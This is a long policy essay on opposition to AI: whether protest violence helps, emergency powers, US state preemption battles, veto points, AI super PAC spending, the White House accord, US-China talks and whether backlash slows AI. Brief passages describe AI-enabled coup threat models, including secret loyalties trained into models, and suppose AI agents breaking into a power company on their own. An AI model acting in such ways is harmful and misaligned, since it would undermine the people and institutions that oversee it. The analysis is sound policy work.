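The number of attacks depends on what counts as opposition to AI. Crowds burned driverless cars in San Francisco in 2024 and Los Angeles in 2025, but the Los Angeles crowd was mainly angry about immigration raids. One determined attacker does not necessarily mean that a movement is turning violent. Theodore Kaczynski, who hated industrial technology, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and no wave of similar attacks followed.

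Peaceful opposition to AI is far more common than violence. SemiAnalysis tracked more than 300 local moratoria on data centres, and National Law Review counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026.

### Does violence help a cause?

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied this question using Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Nonviolent protests received the most sympathetic coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and riots than about civil rights.

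Wasow used rainfall to isolate the effect of violence on votes. Riots broke out in more than 100 American cities after Martin Luther King Jr. was murdered in April 1968. Rain keeps people indoors, so rainy places had fewer riots for a reason unrelated to their politics. By comparing rainier places with drier ones, Wasow estimated that the riots caused a shift of 1.5% to 7.9% among white voters towards the Republicans that November. He concludes that the riots probably won Richard Nixon the presidency.

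The range is wide, and neighbouring counties tend to get the same weather, so there are fewer independent comparisons than the number of counties suggests. The 1992 Los Angeles riot seems to have had the opposite effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared votes on ballot measures in the city before and after it and found a marked shift to the left, apparently because the riot moved more Black and white residents to take part in politics. They measured local votes on policy in a liberal city, while Wasow measured a national election, so violence may gain support nearby and lose it further away.

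Experiments have tested how people respond to smaller acts. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six in which people read about protests for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Extreme tactics, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, reduced support for the movement in all six and support for its central cause in five. In an earlier study of about 800 people, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018) found that reading about anti-racists violently attacking white nationalists made people more sympathetic to the white nationalists. A physical attack on a technology executive could presumably win sympathy for the executive too.

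But violence by one group may help its more moderate allies, which is called a radical flank effect. The same three researchers tested this in 2022 on 2,772 people in two experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate. In each, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group that was either moderate or radical. Radical tactics by the second group, but not radical aims, increased support for the moderate group, because it looked more reasonable by comparison.

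A real campaign produced a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a motorway around London. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But blocking a road is far milder than trying to kill someone, and the effect depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. Few people can name two organisations that campaign about AI, so an attack by someone who had joined PauseAI's chat group could easily discredit all of these organisations.

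### Could unrest give a leader an excuse to seize power?

Governments often answer disorder with emergency powers, as Britain did when it sent troops against the Luddites. A single crime can be enough to prompt this response. Most historians think a lone arsonist set fire to the German parliament in February 1933, and Hitler's government used the fire to justify suspending civil liberties the next day. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Countries declare emergencies when they are already in trouble, so the declarations can't account for all of that difference.

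AI could make such powers easier to abuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out illegal orders, and will fail if enough of them refuse. In South Korea in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops into parliament. Many of the troops held back, legislators voted to overturn the declaration, and Yoon lifted martial law after about six hours.

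If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, far fewer people would be able to refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could go wrong. A head of state might insist that military AI obey him personally. Someone at a developer might train a secret loyalty into a model, which could then spread through the government unnoticed. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy or break into computer networks.

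Surveillance would need fewer people too. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people. A government with a model that can read every message would need only a small fraction of that workforce. To reduce these risks, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that refuse to help with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and rules that stop any one person from controlling the most powerful models.

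Unrest is the weak point in this route, because a leader who wants emergency powers can also find an excuse in a war, a crime wave or immigration. A country with no protests against AI might therefore be hardly any safer. The dangers that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe all depend on who controls the AI. Public opposition could even reduce them, if voters demanded limits on police surveillance or autonomous weapons.

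Unrest would matter most while AI had replaced some soldiers and officials but not all. The leader would still have to persuade the rest to obey, and people obey more readily when they think they are restoring order. Months of rioting over lost jobs might let the leader claim to be doing that, but two attacks that hurt nobody are far from enough.

### What if rulers no longer need workers or soldiers?

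In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho worries about revolts that fail. He argues that unrest has worked because the rich and powerful have always depended on everyone else for labour and military strength. In his account, industrial countries built welfare states to head off the threat of socialist revolution. If AI and robots could do both the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to keep public education or to pay displaced workers an income, and they might even see no reason for most people to exist.

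One way to put the argument is that an elite makes concessions when they cost less than resistance would:

$$C < S + pL,$$

where $C$ is the cost of the concessions, $S$ is what strikes would cost, $p$ is the chance that a revolt succeeds and $L$ is what the elite would lose if it did. Suppose concessions cost 10, strikes would cost 8, and a revolt has a 10% chance of destroying 50. Resistance would cost 8 + 5 = 13, so the elite gives way. If machines then halve both the damage from strikes and the chance of a successful revolt, resistance would cost only 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, and the elite refuses. It still needs half its workers, so people could lose their bargaining power long before AI can do every job.

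Companies might gain the power that workers lost. Carvalho expects that if a few firms came to supply much of the world's cognitive labour, they could cut off a whole country's supply, which he compares to a national strike.

Research on civil resistance supports part of his argument. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people, which made workers more likely to stop cooperating and soldiers more likely to change sides. Both would threaten a ruler much less if the economy and army were automated.

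Carvalho calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. The best reason to doubt it is that people would probably fight back while they still could. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this criticism of other scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI. He argues that they show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" and include feedback that makes the slide worse but none that slows it. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI alone could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives. If he is right, workers could win legal protections while strikes are still effective.

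Those protections would then have to survive after elites stopped needing workers, and some evidence suggests they could. Pensioners don't work or fight, yet democracies pay them generously, partly because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy while drawing enormous wealth from an oil industry that needs few workers, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and still relies on its people for almost everything else. In many countries that found oil under a dictator, the money helped him stay in power.

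## Can divided governments regulate advanced AI?

Workers who want legal protection before AI can replace them need a government that can pass laws and keep them in force. The US Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. Several states have, and since 2025 technology companies and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws, mostly without success. Because power in the US is so widely divided, the federal government struggles both to regulate AI and to stop states from regulating it.

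### The Senate's 99–1 vote

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict. Congress can use this power to set a ceiling, which forbids states from imposing stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to. If Congress gave developers ten days to report a serious accident, California could require a report within three days only if the federal rule were a floor.

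In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress had no rules of its own to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, took up the idea in the Senate. A budget bill can pass there by a simple majority, but its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz tied the halt to broadband grants. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, said this put a $42 billion programme at risk. Cruz's side said only $500 million of new money was at stake.

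The AI moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and two White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

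Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at first agreed with Cruz to shorten the halt to five years and exempt some state laws, as Inside Privacy reports. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the halt, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Senators were less united than the count suggests, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was bound to lose. Republican opponents mostly objected that the halt endangered their own states' laws and internet grants, according to Axios (2025). A senator could object on those grounds without wanting any federal rules on AI.

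### The executive order and the states' response

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried another route with an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't override state laws by order, since preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised, so the order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety and most of those on data centres.

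A year later these efforts had not produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The legal arguments are also uncertain. One is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that restricts the sale of pork from farms in other states.

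The best evidence that the pressure worked comes from Colorado. Its 2024 law would have made companies assess whether their AI discriminated in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to give people notice. But Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it, and the state had postponed it once, so the lawsuits may only have made the state weaken the law sooner.

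Other states kept legislating. California had already enacted SB 53 in September 2025, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). New York's governor signed her state's version in the same month as Trump's order. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite a veto request from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of these laws probably cover narrower subjects than frontier models, such as faked images.

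The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft proposed overriding some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July covers only developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

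The Democrats' victory in November changed the bargaining over the bill. Trahan now wants it to set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not accepted her changes and she may go ahead without him. That could make the bill stronger but harder to pass.

### Veto points

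In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as more people can block it and as their views move further apart. From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, an AI bill needs this much Republican help:

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
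| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

A filibuster lets 41 senators keep most bills from a final vote. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding safety rules for AI.

Committees can also block a bill. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from them. Even a bill with an 80% chance at each of five independent stages would have only a $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ chance of becoming law. The real stages aren't independent, though. A disaster that frightened one committee would frighten the others and perhaps the president too, so the odds could improve at every stage at once.

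Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, welcomes the veto threat and hopes it will push Democrats towards lighter rules. The threat could also result in no law at all. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects many proposals to fail before the 2028 elections. It says measures with support in both parties, such as children's online safety and limits on chip exports, have the best chance of passing.

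Lawmakers can get around some of these hurdles by attaching a measure to a bill that the president can't easily veto. Leaders of both parties in the House, for example, want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers can also build a majority large enough to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is more than two-thirds, but the vote was procedural and some supporters may not back the final bill.

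Congress can also investigate without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can ignore a request, but from January the same Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

### Splits inside both parties

Republicans are split between populists and technology investors. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who portrays technology executives as an oligarchy, campaigned against the ten-year halt. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also opposed it, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced AI. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, one of the two White House advisers who wanted the halt, were on the other side. Both groups helped elect Trump, which may be why his administration has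 proposed preempting state laws while exempting those on child safety.

Democrats agree that AI needs rules but disagree on which ones. Their proposals range from technical standards set by a federal agency to a charter like the one a national bank needs. Trahan has also drafted a bill to make developers liable when their AI does something that would be illegal if a person did it. Democratic governors have often been more cautious than Democratic legislators. Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 after vetoing a stricter safety bill in 2024.

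These splits make it easier to stop a law than to pass one. Blackburn and Cantwell could defeat the ten-year halt together without agreeing on a replacement. To pass a federal safety law, the same senators would have to agree on who tests the models, what happens if a model fails and whether states can pass stricter laws.

### Reversals

Trump rolled back Biden-era AI rules that had required developers to report safety tests to the government. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to test models, has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed and how recent changes in leadership and staffing have affected its capacity and independence.

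Policy has also changed direction under the same president. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, but in September he praised self-policing. In December 2025, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By November 2026, officials were restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

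Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. A statute takes longer to pass, but the next president can't repeal it alone, so Congress has to pass any rules that must outlast an election.

### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups fought over AI in the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which includes Public First Action, wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic.

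The Wall Street Journal counted about $265 million in pledges for political spending on AI. Known spending was much lower, at more than $63 million by Public First and at least $54 million by Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Journal's count may cover more groups, so donors may not have held back the full difference.

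Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. The clearest contest between the two groups was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's original law, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

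Campaign money might matter more by frightening legislators than by choosing winners. A state senator who saw Bores lose may decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and that effect would not show up in election results. Still, public hostility seems to have limited this tactic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. The two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which relays Sledge's figures.

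Both networks draw on fortunes made in AI. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. His warning is a reason to check what Anthropic's preferred rules would cost smaller firms, though SB 53's main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic.

### Can law keep up with AI?

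The European Union's AI Act took about 40 months from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. One way to measure AI's progress over such a period is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. If that length doubles every four months, then over 40 months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{40/4} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024.$$

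If AI models could do one-hour tasks when lawmakers started work, they could do tasks requiring about six months of full-time work by the time the lawmakers finished. Even during the three-year preemption in the FRONTIER Act, the length of tasks that models can do would double nine times, increasing by a factor of 512. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

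The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The research group METR estimated in 2025 that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of only about 52 in 40 months. Nobody knows how long either rate will last. The measure also comes mostly from software tasks with clear right answers, and danger does not rise in proportion to it.

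A law can stay relevant as the technology changes. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities and report accidents applies to stronger models as well as weak ones. Lawmakers can also amend a bill while they debate it. The Commission's first draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and the EU added rules for them after ChatGPT appeared. 40 months is also slow even for legislation. California's legislature took up SB 53 in January 2025 and Newsom signed it that September, a little over two doublings later at the faster rate.

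Rules are most likely to become outdated when they name a particular threshold or technique. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations may not cover a dangerous model if better methods let a developer train it with less compute. Congress could let an agency update the threshold, but the next president might then weaken it.

### What has the White House accord achieved?

Trump's alternative to legislation is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to cover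 the rest of the industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, officials met the companies and set dates. By the end of 2026, the companies are to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have held the first board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord has so far produced a timetable, and it is too early to say whether the companies will keep to it.

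If six leading companies keep their promise to bring in outside auditors, they will have them about three months after making it, far sooner than Congress could have required. But an auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her own firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is a good one. Financial audits have the same problem, and in 2002, after the Enron fraud, Congress created a public body to inspect the firms that carry them out, but the accord includes no similar body.

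Existing law might make the promises slightly more binding. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so it could bring a case against a developer that announced an audit and never held one. Ferguson is already investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. But a company can avoid the risk by promising less, and a future president could lose interest in the accord.

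The deadlines will be a weak test of the accord, because hiring an auditor is cheap. A better test will come when an audit finds a serious fault in a model that is ready for release. The company would have to choose between delaying a product worth billions of dollars and breaking its promise, for which there is no penalty.

### Europe and Britain

The EU has passed the AI Act but is having trouble keeping to the law's timetable. In July 2026, with technical standards late and companies complaining about the cost, it postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Some of these duties will now apply from December 2027 and others from August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission proposed the law.

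Britain has fewer veto points than either, because a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law. The Labour Party won a very large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed a bill to introduce these rules, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. The government's update on AI in September 2026 still listed no such bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one.

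Divided government therefore can't be the whole explanation. Stone found that most Britons want strong laws on AI but few rank it among the country's main problems, so ministers lose little by waiting. American voters now care more, but they face more obstacles.

### Why promises abroad need support at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. At one level, governments bargain with each other. At the other, each needs enough support at home to approve the result and carry it out. He called the set of agreements that a country would approve its "win-set". Writing $W$ for each country's win-set, a deal is possible only if

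$$W_{\text{US}} \cap W_{\text{China}} \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one agreement belongs to both sets.

On a scale from 0 (no limits on AI) to 10 (very strict ones), if the United States would accept anything up to 4 and China anything from 3 to 8, they can agree on a limit between 3 and 4. If American opposition then lowers the US maximum to 2, no agreement is possible, however friendly the two presidents are. A country can also sign an agreement and then fail to carry it out because its legislature refuses, which Putnam called involuntary defection. If China expects the United States to do this, it has little reason to make difficult concessions.

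Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own and Beijing suspected a deliberate attack. But the investor Stephen Wu says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that much depends on whether the two sides define an "incident" and who answers at each end.

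When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this a major achievement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither promise needed a vote in Congress, which made both easier to make but also lets a later president drop them. A treaty would bind the United States more firmly, but it needs 67 votes in the Senate.

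American divisions were already affecting relations with China. The U.S. Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen talks. Officials in Beijing attributed the new limits to disagreements within the administration, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate.

Putnam's theory fits this case only partly. It is often used to explain leaders who want more cooperation than their legislatures do, but here the president may be the main obstacle. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In an October survey, 66% of American voters said they wanted more regulation. Public pressure could therefore make an agreement easier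 if voters rewarded a president for negotiating limits, or harder if they came to see any deal with China as weakness.

### Is slow, divided law safer?

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea from a 1932 opinion by the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. If one state passes a bad law, the other 49 can learn from it. Colorado found problems with its 2024 law and replaced it before it took full effect. A national version might have been much harder to withdraw. Newsom's veto also led to a law that more companies could accept and that two other states have copied.

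Slow procedures block bad laws as well as good ones, so helping Congress act faster on AI could also help bad laws pass. The last big AI proposal to move quickly through the House was a ten-year ban on state regulation, which would have kept states from enforcing laws like SB 53 until 2035. It failed because so many people had the power to object.

Companies reply that the states' experiments are expensive for them. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He argues small firms suffer most, which is plausible because they have fewer lawyers. His association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035 is less persuasive, because about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue based on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies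 would adopt AI.

The argument for state experiments is strongest where the damage is local and easy to see, as when a chatbot harms children in one state. It is weaker for frontier models, because a dangerous model trained in the state with the weakest rules could harm people in all 50. People can also learn from mistakes only if they can recover from them. Waiting may make limits harder to pass if businesses and voters come to depend on AI.

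SB 53 reduces this problem because most leading American developers are based in California, and they are unlikely to write a separate safety framework for every state. But California can't negotiate with China or control chip exports, and a developer could leave the state. Fiefia himself wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states to keep handling matters such as fraud, faked images and children's safety. Congress has not yet passed rules on those catastrophic risks.

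## Would a backlash slow advanced AI or redirect it?

Without a federal law on frontier AI, American opponents of the technology can slow its development only by making it harder for companies to hire, raise money, buy electricity or get permission to build. They have had little success so far. Companies spent record sums on AI in 2026, and models kept improving at about the usual rate. The main interruptions, at OpenAI and Anthropic, followed accidents with the companies' own models. A stronger backlash might slow AI, but it could also push the work abroad, into secrecy or towards less careful developers. Some of those outcomes would be worse than no delay.

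### Could stigma starve AI companies?

Geoffrey Miller argued in May 2023 that moral disgust could delay AGI more than strict regulation would. People tend to treat harmful things as evil and to shun anyone connected with them. Miller expected mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI or deadly misuse to set off this reaction, which would spread from AI companies to everyone who dealt with them. For example, investors who wanted nothing to do with an AI lab would also sell shares in the large company that owned it, until that company closed or sold the lab. He thought developers could lose talent, funding, suppliers and legal permission this way.

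Miller believed AI researchers would be easy to shame, because they were used to prestige and could find well-paid work in fields such as gaming or cybersecurity. There has been no exodus. Anthropic had fewer than 200 employees in mid-2023, and by September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic did warn investors in the filing about a political risk to its staff, but that risk was visa decisions by a hostile government, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

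AI companies have not run short of funding either. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, the company told investors that some of them might stay away if they found its environmental and social policies inadequate. But investors seem to worry much more about profit than morality. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to doubts about whether their AI spending will pay off.

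Miller's argument about money could become more important. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had $36.4 billion left over after paying for their investments. A year later they were about $45 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays figures from the Financial Times. A company that builds data centres from its own profits can ignore squeamish investors. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion from outside and Meta $95 billion, so they will find such investors harder to ignore.

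No major supplier appears to have dropped a developer on moral grounds. Google and Amazon have each sold Anthropic cloud contracts worth more than $100 billion. Opponents have been more effective at obstructing the supply of electricity, which Miller mentioned only in passing. Oracle was planning a data centre campus in New Mexico to supply OpenAI with computing power. In September 2026 it cited force majeure, a contract term for events beyond a company's control, after environmental groups and regulatory setbacks made it hard to secure power. In the most prominent case of a developer being treated as tainted, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's tools in certain offensive operations, which is nothing like what Miller had in mind.

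Opponents have made the most progress on legal permission. Local voters have chosen to restrict data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. But these rules apply to buildings, so a developer can still train its model in another state. Miller hoped for a much wider ban. He argued that if most of the world came to see AGI research as evil, people would report secret projects as they would report terrorists, and governments could agree to prohibit the research. He cited human cloning as a technology that was fairly easy to ban once people had stigmatised it, but the attempt at a binding worldwide treaty on cloning failed.

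Miller's argument concerned the years up to 2043, so three years of contrary evidence can't refute it. The bigger problem for the argument is that about half of American adults now use chatbots. People can despise an industry and keep buying from it. Smokers did so for decades, and tobacco companies never ran short of staff or money.

### Does fast progress create its own brakes?

In *Homeostatic AI Progress* (2025), Anton Leicht suggests that AI progress may limit itself, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. In his account, faster progress creates three kinds of resistance, whether or not people see AI as evil. First, a lab that suddenly has to serve hundreds of millions of customers needs lawyers, marketers and managers, and may lose the culture that produced its breakthroughs. Second, chips that are running models for customers can't also train new ones, and companies can't quickly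 get more because decisions made years earlier largely determine the supply. Third, the public and politicians react more strongly when change comes too fast for institutions to adapt.

Leicht compares this to a law of physics, Amontons' first law, under which friction grows in proportion to load. Proportional resistance would slow AI down without limiting its speed. Let $v_0$ be the pace that the technology would allow with no resistance, $v$ the actual pace and $k$ the strength of the resistance:

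$$v = v_0 - kv, \quad\text{so}\quad v = \frac{v_0}{1+k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.5, a $v_0$ of 6 gives an actual pace of 4, and a $v_0$ of 12 gives 8, so resistance reduces the pace by a third in both cases. For progress to limit itself, resistance has to grow faster than the pace does. If resistance grows with the square of the pace, then $v = v_0 - kv^2$. With $k$ still at 0.5, tripling $v_0$ from 4 to 12 only doubles the actual pace, from 2 to 4.

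Leicht gives a reason to expect the steeper kind of resistance. He argues that people and institutions can absorb gradual change but not sudden change. He contrasts the automation of weaving, which was abrupt and led to violence, with the automation of farming, which was slow enough for workers to move to towns. The Swing riots make farming a doubtful example, though he may have been thinking of later farm machinery.

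Leicht also conceded that AI could escape these limits, for example by speeding up AI research itself. He doubted this would help much, because he didn't think a shortage of competent engineers was holding developers back, and because faster research would still need chips. But he accepted that readers who expect software to improve itself rapidly would find his theory unconvincing. This exception looks more important now than it did in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes AI that improves its successors as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic has also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

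Developers could also keep advancing their models without releasing them, which would give the public little to react to. Leicht thought they couldn't afford this, since investors would want proof that AI was useful before paying for the next, much larger data centre. Anthropic's finances support his view. The company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Without paying customers, it could not meet those commitments for long. But a government could pay instead, or a developer might earn enough from a few large clients whose use of AI the public rarely sees.

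### What slowed down in 2026?

Capital spending is one of the first places to look for signs that opposition is already holding back the industry. The four largest builders of data centres spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The table shows how much each planned to spend over the year, in billions of dollars.

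| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The companies raised their plans by about $80 billion in the same months that Republicans were turning against data centres. Microsoft cut its plan in October because other companies delivered capacity late, and local opposition may or may not have contributed. Bank of America expects spending by the largest data-centre companies to reach as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

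These plans are global and predate the November elections. The totals show that opponents haven't frightened the companies into building less, but they don't prove that opponents had no effect, because spending can also rise when opposition makes each site more expensive.

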